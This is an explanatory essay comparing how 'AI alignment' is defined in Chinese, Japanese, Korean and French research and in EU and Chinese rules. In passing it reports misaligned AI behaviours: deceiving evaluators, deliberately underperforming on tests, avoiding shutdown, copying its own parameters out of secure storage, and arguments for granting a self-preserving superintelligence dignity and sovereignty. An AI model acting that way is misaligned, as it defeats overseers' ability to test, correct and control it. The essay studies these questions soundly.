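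The rules also conflict with one another. Using two language models, the researchers found 80,901 pairs that could apply to the same situation but would be hard to satisfy together. They turned these into 404,505 moral dilemmas and tested 17 models on a sample of 10,998. At least one model chose differently from the others in 65% of the sample. The corpus can therefore show how models rank competing values, but not which ranking is right.

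In this work, the system is a language model and the standard is an official set of values as interpreted by the researchers, their reviewers and Qwen. Success means choosing matching answers or scoring well on tests of moral judgement. This differs from InstructGPT, where the standard was the user's intention. It also narrows Russell's value alignment from human values in general to one national framework, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not cover all values in Chinese society. The work leaves out what a model is trying to do and whether people can correct it.

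### National, universal or built into the machine

Other Chinese authors disagree about whether the standard should be national. Chu, Xia and Wu (2024), in *Practices and strategies for AI value alignment*, compare governance in China, Europe and the United States. They want AI to follow values that are 合情合法合意识形态, or consistent with human feeling, the law and ideology. They also hope for a universally agreed system of values, but don't explain in their abstract what should happen when it conflicts with a country's ideology.

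In *人工智能价值对齐的目标* ("The goal of AI value alignment"), Gan and Peng choose a standard meant to stand above both individual users and communities. They call it natural justice and define it using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Participants should treat similar encounters as rounds of one endlessly repeated game, even when the other players change. They should cooperate in the first round, then reward cooperation, punish betrayal, and make amends after betraying someone. Gan and Peng say three methods lead to this rule, including asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Reciprocity is easier to turn into a formula than harmony or patriotism, but it is a weak guide to treating those who cannot reward or punish anyone, such as infants.

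Jin and Liu are more concerned with how a machine comes to act on values. They want AI systems to have something like the mechanisms of human moral judgement, including one process for quick intuitions and another for deliberate reasoning. In their view, copying people's behaviour is not enough for true value alignment. They return to the question of what produces a system's good behaviour, which preference training left out. However, their proposal is a conceptual framework, and a system with humanlike moral reasoning could still reach bad conclusions, as people do.

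One argument in legal scholarship is that value alignment should be a pillar of Chinese AI governance. Regulators can forbid harmful outputs and punish companies afterwards, but neither measure gives a model any tendency to avoid harm. On this view, developers should build legal and ethical norms into models during training, and companies should demonstrate the result through tests, regular reports and outside audits. The argument applies to biased lending software as well as to future superintelligence, so it keeps much of the older meaning of "alignment". Its weak point is measurement, because auditors can more easily check whether a company ran an alignment test than whether its model is aligned.

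### Xia's "value symbiosis"

All these proposals assume that people should supply the values and machines should adopt them. Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this one-way alignment and wants to replace it with "value symbiosis" (价值共生).

Xia, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, distinguishes two reasons why an AI system might not do what people want: today's systems may be too limited to understand what an instruction implies, and a superintelligent system might understand perfectly but have aims of its own. Xia uses "value alignment" only for the first problem. MIRI had reserved "aligned" for machines smarter than people, so Xia's usage is almost the opposite.

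Xia argues that even this limited form of alignment may be impossible with current methods, because human values depend on common sense that nobody has fully written down, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift. A machine also has to know which facts matter at a given moment. Xia borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a robot must fetch a battery from a room with a time bomb. The first robot pulls out the cart holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same cart and explodes. A second robot considers the consequences of its actions, but spends its time on irrelevant ones, such as whether the colour of the room will change. A third is still sorting the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes.

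The evidence for this claim is mixed. Language models have learned much common sense from text, and GPT-4 inferred that a child's bowl might not be microwave-safe. But in a problem close to Dennett's, the models that controlled robots often failed to connect an object with its danger, even when they could describe that danger in text.

Xia's solution is to give AI a vulnerable body that it has to maintain. People can pick out what is relevant because some things help them survive and others hurt them. A machine with similar needs could do the same, but it would then develop values of its own, which might be hostile to people. Xia proposes two principles for living with such machines.

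The first principle is mutual benefit. Machines might prefer to live in deserts, or do physical and dangerous work while people write poetry. They might also process data for people, who would generate the machines' electricity. The second principle is mutual recognition, under which people and machines accept that the other has value in itself. Xia considers this necessary because people also fight over religion and politics, and shared material interests do not always prevent such wars.

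The first arrangement seems unstable. Xia says that designers must not let a superintelligence produce every resource it needs or become more general than people. But a system that stayed within these limits would hardly be superintelligent, and one that outgrew them would no longer need people to make its electricity. The second principle seems to be a form of alignment, because a machine that reliably recognizes the value of human beings agrees with a standard that people care about very much.

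Xia presents alignment and symbiosis as answers to different stages of technology, and warns that each solution may create a new risk.

### When people adapt to the machine

Sun and Wang, of Southeast University in Nanjing, accept Xia's idea of mutual recognition but worry about the danger, already present, that people will start to adopt the values of AI systems. They call this "reverse value alignment" (逆向价值对齐).

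They describe three stages. In "value deception", a system appears to share human values, or a company advertises it as ethical, and people stop checking. In the "transfer of sovereignty", people rely on AI when forming their own judgements, and may begin to phrase questions, and even think, in ways that suit the machine. In "reverse colonization", society prioritizes what AI handles well and neglects what nobody can calculate. People bring this about through their own dependence, without any machine having to intend it.

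This process could make a system look better aligned without any change to the system. Suppose people approve of 70% of a chatbot's answers. If they approve of 85% of the same answers after using it for two years, its score has risen only because their standards changed. Kanwal and Tran, writing in English, raised the same objection to recommender systems that satisfy preferences they helped create. Sun and Wang do not measure how far this has gone, and they support their three stages mainly with philosophical argument.

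They propose aligning people and AI in three other respects before trying to align values. They would treat AI as a second party with its own standing, at least in theory, and make it subject to supervision and even sanctions. They would give it a body, so it could learn values through more than text and numerical feedback. They would also give it a limited lifespan, because they believe human values grew out of people's awareness that they are vulnerable and will die. A model's performance could decline on a schedule until it stopped working, and designers would cap its abilities, computing resources and social influence.

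This widens and shifts the meaning of alignment, which now involves matching the status, experience and lifespan of people and machines, as well as the machine's behaviour. The limits might be useful even if the theory behind them is wrong, since a model with little computing power can do less damage. But they are a form of control. Making a system stop working after three years does not give it human values, and it could do serious harm in the meantime.

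### Reasons instead of values

Another objection comes from metaethics, the philosophical study of what moral judgements mean and what they rest on. In *"Value Alignment" or "Reason Alignment"?*, Li Ya-ming argues that value alignment depends on the disputed assumption that a machine with the right values will do the right thing.

According to Li, theories that define right action in terms of value have trouble explaining what value is and accounting for duties, such as keeping a promise when breaking it would do slightly more good. Li prefers to explain value through rightness, and rightness through reasons, which are considerations that count for or against an action.

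Suppose a patient asks a medical chatbot whether a lump might be cancer. A chatbot aligned with honesty and kindness would still have to determine which value matters more here. A chatbot aligned with reasons would consider that the patient asked a direct question and needs the answer to decide about treatment, and that a blunt reply might cause panic. It might then answer truthfully but gently.

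Li's approach makes it easier to see why a system chose an action, so people who disagree can dispute a particular reason. The reasons still have to be weighed against one another, which is where many moral disagreements begin. The approach also keeps the basic structure of alignment, because the system must still agree with a human standard.

*An Analysis of Meta-value Norms in Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment* replies to Xia's and Li's criticisms. It treats symbiosis and reason alignment as bottom-up methods that cannot replace an overall principle. As that principle, it proposes that people and machines should live together in a way that everyone could adopt as a general rule. More specific values would be open to revision, but anyone who wanted to revise them would have to give the fullest possible reasons. This brings both alternatives back under the name "value alignment". The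 paper leaves open who would decide whether the reasons are good enough, and whether machines would have a say.

### Is value alignment a "pseudo-concept"?

Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the Tencent Research Institute, wants to abandon the concept of value alignment. In 2024 he argued for viewing it as still developing. In a 2026 essay he withdrew that view and called value alignment a "pseudo-concept" based on three false assumptions.

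The first assumption is that people can define the values in question. Against this, Wang cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that ultimate values such as liberty, equality and security conflict and cannot be measured on a common scale. The second is that humanity is a single party with whom an AI system can agree. Wang argues that in practice a few private companies on the American West Coast write down values on everyone's behalf, which he calls "value ghostwriting". The third is that influence runs only from people to machines. Wang rejects this too, agreeing with Sun and Wang that AI is also changing what people value.

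Wang compares much of today's alignment work to airport checks that reassure passengers without stopping terrorists. He calls it "alignment theatre", after Bruce Schneier's term "security theatre". He would replace alignment with deliberation, in which the people affected repeatedly discuss what AI should do. Companies would have to disclose who wrote a model's values, who took part, how they resolve conflicts, and how much money and computing power they spend on alignment. Social scientists would lead research into how AI changes people. Public debate would drop terms such as "superintelligence" and focus on problems people can already observe.

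His objection to ghostwriting is the strongest part of the essay, and it applies in China too. Wu and colleagues name their sources and describe their reviewers, but they took the framework from official doctrine and give no rule for deciding which value should take priority in their 80,901 conflicting pairs. Berlin's argument would apply to those conflicts as much as to any American company's principles.

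Wang's conclusion that alignment is a pseudo-concept does not follow. Christiano's intent alignment concerns one operator's wishes and requires no account of what humanity values. Deliberation can settle only what the standard should be. If a well-run public assembly decided how a medical chatbot should behave, engineers would still have to make it behave that way and check that it did. Wang also treats OpenAI's decision to disband its superalignment team in 2024 as a sign that the concept is failing, but that decision is better evidence of the company's priorities than of whether the problem can be solved.

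Zilan Qian, who published an English translation of the essay, agrees that humanity is not one party and that influence runs both ways. In her notes, she calls the charge of theatre too harsh because she thinks alignment researchers do real and important work. She also doubts that governments should deal only with risks they can already observe, since AI may develop faster than they can make policy. According to a similar assessment in the newsletter *Silicon Ranch*, Wang "hits on some legitimate frustrations, but he can't offer a better solution."

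### Language, discipline and politics

These authors differ most clearly by discipline. Computer scientists build datasets and compare test scores, psychologists want to model moral judgement, and management researchers study companies. The philosophers ask whether machines should adopt human values at all. Neither language nor the political system can explain much of the variation, because these authors write about the same country in the same few years, and most write in Chinese.

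The philosophical objections also resemble arguments made in English. Xia relies on Dreyfus and Dennett for the problem of common sense and on Axel Honneth and Charles Taylor for recognition. Xia also cites a 2024 English article by Simon Friederich, which had already proposed that liberal democracies aim for symbiosis instead of alignment as AI becomes more general.

Language seems to matter less. Ji and colleagues gave the same definition in English and Chinese, so translating the word need not change its meaning. Sun and Wang do base part of their argument on the Chinese word, claiming that 对齐 already implies a balance between two sides. The phrase "human–machine alignment" also does not specify which side should adjust. But English speakers, too, say that two allies are aligned without meaning that one obeys the other. Translation can still obscure a claim. The English abstract of Chu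 and colleagues' article renders the phrase about feeling, law and ideology as "unity, legality, and ideology", which loses the appeal to human feeling.

Political setting has the clearest effect on the choice of standard, though it does not lead all researchers to the same one. Wu and colleagues start from values that the Party promotes, and Chu and colleagues include ideology among their criteria. Chinese rules for generative AI also refer to official values, which gives developers a reason to test for them. But Gan and Peng reject any standard tied to one community, and Ji and colleagues refer to human values in general.

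In several cases the cause is uncertain. Controllability is a prominent aim in Chinese policy documents, but it was also part of MIRI's agenda in 2014, and Ji and colleagues could have taken it from either. Wang's complaint about American companies might reflect national rivalry, his employer's commercial position or a concern about democratic legitimacy that many Americans share. Qian suggests that his essay may also have been influenced by Chinese laboratories having less money and computing power to spare for alignment. Readers also cannot tell from published articles which arguments the writers decided not to make. None of the critics discussed here asks whether the core socialist values are the right standard for Chinese AI, and their silence could mean agreement, caution or an interest in other questions.

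## The word in Japanese, Korean and European-language research

Chinese authors translated "alignment" with an ordinary verb, and Korean authors did much the same. Japanese authors mostly borrowed the English noun, and French already had *alignement*. All these words had technical uses before AI researchers gave them a new one.

| Term | Everyday meaning | Older technical use |
|---|---|---|
| アライメント, also spelled アラインメント (Japanese) | None; it spells out the English word | Setting the angles of a car's wheels |
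| 정렬 (*jeongnyeol*, Korean) | Lining things up | Sorting a list of data |
| *alignement* (French) | Lining things up | Bringing the axes of machine parts into line |

### Japanese: a borrowed noun and several translations

Japanese writers have also tried translating the word. Around 2017, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence translated "aligned" in the title of *Ethically Aligned Design*, guidelines from the engineering association IEEE, as 調和した ("harmonized"). *検索エンジンを指向した LLMのアラインメント* ("Aligning LLMs for search engines"), a 2025 paper on generating web pages, uses the borrowed noun but explains it as 調整 ("adjustment"). A version of the Japanese Wikipedia article on AI alignment uses the borrowed noun for the research field but 整合した ("consistent") for an aligned system.

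Of these translations, "harmony" doesn't specify which side adapts to the other, "adjustment" is something an engineer does to a model, and "consistency" (整合) describes the result. Machine-learning researchers also use 整合 for matters unrelated to values. For example, Ohi, Ukai and colleagues use it to criticize DPO in *自己回帰性を組み込んだ直接選好最適化* ("Direct preference optimization with autoregression built in"). A language model writes an answer one token at a time, but DPO's reward formula scores only the whole answer, so the two processes are not 整合. Their version scores the answer as the model writes it, and it outperformed standard DPO.

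One Japanese author writes "value alignment" as 価値アライメント, which translates "value" and borrows "alignment". None of the Japanese authors discussed here uses 価値整合, which would translate both words.

### A lawyer's definition

In *法律学としての AI アライメント* ("AI alignment as legal science"), the lawyer Yoshinori Okamoto points out that the word has no established definition and uses one from an earlier 2023 paper. Under that definition, aligning an AI system means making it conform to the goals people intended and to social norms, which include law as well as ethics.

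Okamoto considers a definition based only on intentions too narrow. If a user tells an AI system to break the law and it obeys, it has done what the user intended, so Christiano's definition would count it as aligned, but a lawyer could not call that a success.

Okamoto also finds a purely ethical standard too narrow, because many illegal acts are not obviously unethical, and companies employ whole departments to identify them. Ethical standards also change at no definite date. Okamoto remembers when Japanese hospitals had ashtrays in their waiting rooms. As a child, Okamoto asked someone there to stop smoking, and a parent apologized profusely to the smoker. By the standards of the time, the child was in the wrong. Nobody can say when smoking in a hospital became unethical, although the dates when the passive smoking laws took effect are on record.

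Okamoto's main technical proposal is a "compliance architecture", in which one component judges whether an output is legal before the system releases it. An image generator would compare each new picture with the pictures it was trained on and release it only if the component found no possibility of "similarity" under copyright law. The design resembles the safety filters that control engineers attach to language models, and it also depends on the quality of a classifier. Okamoto acknowledges that there are too few court rulings to train one. Specialists would have to judge many more cases, and a permanent "data income" would pay people for data that passed a review. Governments could fund this as they fund roads.

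The alternative is a "super clean architecture", trained only on data with no copyright problems. Okamoto presents both as tentative sketches and reports no experiments.

InstructGPT's standard is the user's intention, and this definition adds norms that protect other people. These norms include ethics as well as law, so alignment requires more than obeying the law. But Okamoto gives no rule for when law and ethics conflict, as they often would for a system in a country with unjust laws.

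In *AI alignment language* (2024), Tamori, Yoshizawa and Mogi define the field's aim as making AI operate in accordance with human ethics, values and goals. They are developing a programming language so that developers can specify those goals themselves. A programming language can make a rule precise, but developers still have to know which rule they want, a concern Wiener raised in 1960.

### What Japanese projects train models to do

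LLM-jp, a project to build open Japanese language models, began in May 2023 as a study group of about 30 researchers. In the lecture slides *LLM-jp*, Kurohashi (2024), the director of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, gives culture and economic security as reasons for Japan to have such a model. Kurohashi thought ChatGPT's training data contained far too little Japanese text. The group promised to publish its models, data, tools and failures.

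Those are reasons to build a Japanese model and train it on Japanese text. Researchers who fine-tune Japanese models on preference pairs usually have more specific aims.

In *DPOを用いた日本語LLMの安全性向上* ("Improving the safety of Japanese LLMs with DPO"), Katsumata (2025) tried to make models respond properly to harmful requests without making them much less useful. The study used AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset that defines kinds of harm and pairs harmful requests with ideal answers. An OpenAI model graded the answers on a five-point scale, with the top grade reserved for answers that were both safe and useful. The main measure was the share of answers graded acceptable. A suitable combination of DPO and training to imitate good answers made the models safer.

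An American company's model therefore judges harm by a Japanese dataset's standard. If this judge fails to detect something that is offensive in Japan but not in the United States, the score won't reflect it. The aim is to prevent harm from ordinary chatbots, and the test doesn't cover what a much more capable system might try to do.

Other researchers work on getting models to follow instructions. Moriyama, Kodama and Nakayama, in *LLMの日本語指示追従性向上のための人工データセットの構築* ("Building artificial datasets to improve how LLMs follow Japanese instructions"), start with a small set of handwritten examples and have a language model produce more. Each answer in this set becomes the preferred answer in a preference pair, and a language model writes the rejected one. The researchers then filter the data with a measure of overlapping text and an AI judge. Training on the filtered data improved instruction following.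 As with DriveDPO, nobody had to compare the two outputs, because the researchers assumed from the start which one was better.

The search-engine paper uses a more commercial standard. Its researchers, from Yokohama City University and the internet company CyberAgent, collected web pages through Google searches and asked people to rate some of them. They used the ratings to train a language model, partly with DPO, to write pages meant to rank higher in search results. The new pages were better and longer.

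In this usage, a language model is aligned with readers' ratings of web pages. The target shifts from the user's intention to an audience's approval, and readers can approve of a page that isn't true. Of the three studies, only this one has "alignment" in its title, and its goal is the furthest from human values in general. The titles of the other two give their goals as safety and instruction following.

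### Mutual alignment

The older concern about highly capable AI also has Japanese advocates. In slides from the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese organization, Hayashi (2025) discusses how OpenAI invited outside researchers to test its o3 model before release. Hayashi counts the work of outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research as alignment research. This is close to what Ji and colleagues call backward alignment, which includes gathering evidence about whether a system is aligned.

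Yamakawa (2024) argues in *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity") that current alignment research treats a superintelligence as a tool to be controlled, although people may be unable to keep control of it. Yamakawa also objects on moral grounds, arguing that ethical consistency would require people to recognize such a system's dignity if it tried to preserve itself and reacted to its circumstances with something like pain.

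Yamakawa proposes 相互アライメント, "mutual alignment", in which people and superintelligent systems recognize each other's sovereignty and adjust to each other. A superintelligence would think much faster than people, so an AI modelled on the human brain would act as a go-between, thinking in a human way but at close to the superintelligence's speed.

The plan still requires ordinary alignment. People would have to be confident that the go-between represented them honestly, and checking this could be as hard as checking the superintelligence.

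Okamoto, too, calls alignment a human-centred idea and expects people will need to grant rights to AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Some supporters of coexistence have joined the AI Alignment Network, which opened an "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter" in January 2026. The chapter grew out of a 2025 manifesto calling for people and AIs to "live in symbiosis and flourish together". Xia made a similar proposal in Chinese, so there is little reason to consider mutual alignment distinctively Japanese.

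### Korean: alignment as a method for ethical AI

In February 2025, a journal of South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) published *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Ethics Based Alignment Technology*, a survey of AI 정렬 ("AI alignment") by N.W. Kim, D.S. Lee and colleagues. They define the term as designing an AI system so that its behaviour and goals match human values and intentions. They write "value alignment" as 가치정렬, translating both words.

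They treat alignment as one technical way to make AI ethical. Their glossary defines ethics as the principles, safety as the work of preventing unexpected behaviour and harm, and alignment as the design process. But they do not always use the terms distinctly. In the introduction they say a chapter will cover patents for "safety-based AI alignment", but in the chapter's heading they call the same patents "ethical AI".

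Some researchers now also apply the term to older scandals. The Korean chatbot Iruda (이루다) launched in December 2020 and closed within a month, after controversies over sexual harassment, hate speech and breaches of privacy law. The ETRI researchers say the case made AI ethics widely known in South Korea, but they discuss it as an example of misaligned AI. They say the same of a health-care algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores because it used medical spending as a proxy for need, and less money was spent on their care. Researchers could study both failures without the word "alignment", which here mostly renames an existing concern.

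The survey also covers the concerns that led MIRI to use the word, including the risk that a highly capable AI might deceive people, acquire computing power or avoid being switched off. It distinguishes outer alignment, in which the goal people set matches human values, from inner alignment, in which the system learns that goal. Ji and colleagues' reward hacking and goal misgeneralization are failures of outer and inner alignment respectively. The survey's example of an inner failure is a medical system that recommends unnecessary treatment to earn more reward, but this is better described as an outer failure because the reward itself is wrong.

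For values that differ between cultures, the ETRI researchers point to WorldValuesBench, a dataset of more than 20 million examples built from 94,728 people's answers to a survey in 64 countries. In a case study of 36 questions, its developers compared the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of answers from people of a given background. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match.

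Suppose 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a group choose answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives the same answers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3, or one step. A model that always chose the group's favourite answer, 4, would also be one step away, because it would ignore the 60% who chose something else. Matching the whole spread of answers is therefore a stricter way to represent a culture than training a model on the most popular answer. But the distance measures how well a model can reproduce opinions, which may not affect how it behaves.

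Another dataset in the survey, VisAlign, compares how people and AI models recognize pictures. Some of its images are clear, some are ambiguous, and some show things the model should decline to identify. The ETRI researchers list it among datasets for aligning AI with human values, although it measures how closely models match human eyesight.

The survey's tests are narrower than its definition. They score a model's output for toxicity, bias, factual accuracy and ethical judgement, although the ETRI researchers warn that a model might behave safely during training and pursue something else once in use. The researchers review other people's methods and do not train their own model. Their survey shows how broad the Korean term can be, but one survey can't show how most Korean researchers use it.

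### French: an old word with a fixed reference

French researchers already have their own word, *alignement*. The Office québécois de la langue française, which recommends French terms in Quebec, defines it in mechanical engineering as making the axes of two or more machine parts coincide. When a motor drives a pump, a mechanic uses the pump's axis as the reference. The mechanic first makes the motor's axis parallel to it, then brings the two together.

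This older meaning specifies which part has to move and what it has to match, and it provides a clear test of success. Sun and Wang claim that the Chinese word 对齐 implies a balance between two sides, but the French definition treats one side as fixed, as most definitions of AI alignment do. AI researchers have no fixed reference like the pump's axis, because people disagree about values and their values change.

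Official vocabularies may be slow to record the AI sense of "alignment". *50 termes clés de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), from France's Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française, has no entry for *alignement*. The list recommends French equivalents for English terms, such as *dialogueur* for "chatbot", but "alignment" hardly needs one because *alignement* is already a French word. French researchers can use it without official approval, so its absence from the list is weak evidence about how they use it and no evidence about German or Spanish.

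## What laws and official guidance mean by alignment

A regulator's use of "alignment" matters to engineers because companies may then have to prove something about their products, whereas the inclusion of *alignement* in a French terminology list makes little difference to them. The European Union uses "alignment" in its AI Act and an accompanying code of practice, but neither text defines it. China's rules for chatbots instead specify prohibited content and pass rates.

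### "Human intent" in the AI Act

The AI Act is binding throughout the EU. Article 1, in the copy kept by the policy archive ETO, includes health, safety and fundamental rights among the interests the law protects. "Alignment" appears in the preamble, whose numbered recitals help courts interpret the law but create no duties of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the possible risks of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks.

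The same phrase appears in the Bletchley Declaration. The EU and 28 countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States and China, endorsed the declaration at a British summit in November 2023. It is not binding either, and neither text specifies whose intent counts. A chatbot that helps its user commit fraud acts in line with the user's intent but probably not with its developer's.

The Act's binding duties do not depend on the word "alignment". Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose harmful effects could spread widely. These companies must assess and reduce the risks. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* page, this includes evaluating a model before its first release and documenting adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The rules for general-purpose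 models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them a year later.

### "Human values" in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. It is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that companies can use it to demonstrate compliance, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance, and companies that do not sign can demonstrate it in other ways.

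The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further than the recital. It lists ten "propensities" that companies should consider as possible sources of systemic risk, including misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values. It gives "disregard for fundamental rights" as an example of the second. The chapter's glossary defines terms such as "deception" and "near miss", but not "misalignment".

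The surrounding text still narrows the meaning. Samwald and colleagues describe propensities as a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, so testers can look for misalignment in what a model does. This description is closer to Leike and colleagues' 2018 definition than to Christiano's, which concerned what a system is trying to do.

The Code also lists separately several failures that other writers include in misalignment. InstructGPT's developers counted untruthful answers as misalignment, but the Code has a separate entry for invented facts and misinformation. Okamoto's definition of alignment includes obeying the law, which the Code covers under "lawlessness". Soares and Fallenstein wanted an aligned system to accept correction, and the Code lists harmful resistance to changed goals as its own propensity. The overlap matters little in practice, because a company has to consider all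 ten entries whatever it calls a particular failure.

The chapter mentions intent and values together again when it defines loss of control, one of four risks that every signatory must assess. People have lost control when they can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and one possible cause is "misalignment with human intent or values". The other three risks are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. They show why agreement with intent is not enough, because a model that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent is following its user's intent.

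The chapter covers models, not "AI systems" such as a chatbot app built on a model. Companies should still take the surrounding software into account as far as they can foresee it.

### What a company has to show

The Code requires a company to show that the systemic risks from its model are acceptable, but not to prove that the model is aligned. To assess the risks, the company works out how each one might cause harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with limits it has set itself, leaving a safety margin.

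For the four specified risks, these limits must be measurable and defined by what the model can do. The company may also consider the model's propensities, but doesn't have to include them in the limits. A badly misaligned model could therefore pose an acceptable risk because it is too weak to do much harm. That may be a good reason to allow its release, but it would not justify calling the model aligned.

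Before release, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain how the company intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. This description, which the company writes itself, is the closest the Code comes to a standard for alignment.

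The report must also include every test result relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation no longer hold. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

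Some of the testing rules address a weakness of preference training, which is that labelers see only a model's outputs. Testers must try to prevent the model from deceiving them, for instance if it deliberately does badly on a test. Where appropriate, they should have access to the model's internal workings and to a version with few or no safeguards.

Tests must also match the way people are likely to use the model, including the tools it will have. In the trials by Sun, Leet and colleagues, models refused far fewer unsafe tasks when they moved a robot's gripper than when they answered in text, so a company that expects customers to put its model in robots could not rely on refusal rates measured in chat.

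After release, signatories must report serious incidents. If a model copies its own parameters out of secure storage, for example, the company must tell the AI Office within five days of learning of the breach. This deadline applies without anyone having to decide whether the model was misaligned.

### China's list of risks

China's binding measures on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold the core socialist values, the official list on which Wu and colleagues based their corpus. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

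The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, turns this requirement into tests. The standard is formally a recommended one, but providers have a strong reason to follow it because officials can use it when they register and test services that can shape public opinion. The editors of the English translation think it is unclear how far officials can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

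The requirements do not mention alignment. They refer to a list of 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates core socialist values, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, and pornography. The other four cover discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The table shows the main tests of a model's output.

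| Test | Minimum number of questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that contain none of the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A general-purpose chatbot should answer some questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a provider cannot pass by having its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

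An overall pass rate can hide complete failure on one risk. If a provider has the minimum 2,000 test questions, including the minimum 50 on age discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 on age discrimination. A model that gives a discriminatory answer to all 25 and makes no other mistake scores 97.5%. The refusal test might not catch the problem either. If 20 of its 500 questions concern this risk, a model that answers those 20 and refuses the rest still refuses 96%. SafeVLA's limit on average violations had a similar weakness.

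The standard also calls for answers that are more helpful and better match what users intend. These were InstructGPT's goals too, but the standard sets no pass mark for them. Providers only have to show that they have technical measures for improving accuracy and reliability. The standard suggests fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so Chinese companies can do, under the heading of safety, much of what OpenAI called alignment.

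The English wording of that heading depends on how the translator renders 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security". The standard's own English title uses "security", but the translators mostly chose "safety" because the text is mainly about preventing unforeseen problems rather than deliberate attacks.

### China's broader framework

In September 2025, two bodies under China's internet regulator issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It is not binding, but it covers many more kinds of risk than the chatbot standard, including job losses and the loss of human control over AI. Sheehan and Singer report that regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt its system for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five grades, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent the AI is, what people use it for and how widely.

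The framework's appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. It says developers should build in controls so "that humans retain the final decision-making authority", and it suggests circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. The framework thus covers correction and control, which are concerns in MIRI's 2014 agenda that the chatbot standard's output tests leave out.

Such guidance can quickly lead to more formal standards. Four months after the first version, TC260, the committee responsible, published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China covered a newer version, 3.0, in September 2026.

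| Text | Binding? | What it covers | Standard | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | No | Advanced AI | Human intent | None |
| AI Act, Recital 110 | No, but it helps interpret binding rules | General-purpose models | Human intent | None in the recital; Article 55 requires evaluations |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance | The most capable general-purpose models | Human intent and human values | Tests, risk estimates and a report to the AI Office |
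| China's 2023 measures | Yes | Generative AI services for the public | Core socialist values, among other duties | Security assessment and registration for services that can shape opinion |
| China's 2025 standard | Recommended | Generative AI services for the public | Absence of 31 listed risks | Pass rates, refusal tests and records |
| Framework 2.0 | No | AI in many sectors | Human control, among other principles | None |

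### Three products that might be called "aligned"

Suppose three companies want to advertise their products as aligned. One sells a chatbot with a toxicity filter, another a car tuned to raters' preferences, and the third a household robot trained with a limit on unsafe behavior, like SafeVLA's. The Chinese standard covers only the chatbot. The Code would apply only to the company that supplied the underlying model, and only if that model were among the most capable. But the wording of both texts can still be used to test the companies' claims, and the table shows what each company could truthfully say.

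| Product | Agrees with human intent (Code) | Agrees with human values (Code) | Free of the listed risks (Chinese standard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a toxicity filter | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown; depends on its answers before filtering |
| Car tuned to raters' preferences | Yes, if the developer's intent counts, but only in test scenes | Not shown | Not shown; it may endanger others |
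| Robot trained under a cost limit | Yes, if the developer's intent counts, but only on average | Not shown | Not shown; it may endanger others |

Under the Code, an output filter is a mitigation, which a company adds to make a risk acceptable. The filter does not change the model's tendencies. The chatbot company could truthfully say that the filtered text rarely exceeds a toxicity limit, but this would not show that the model does what anyone intends, because polite nonsense also passes the filter. It would not show respect for fundamental rights either, since a polite answer can still reveal someone's private information.

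The Chinese standard applies its 90% pass mark to the model's direct output, before any further processing, so a filter that deletes finished answers would not help the chatbot pass. CBF-LLM is harder to classify because it changes the probabilities of possible words before the model writes one. An assessor would have to decide whether the resulting text is still the model's direct output.

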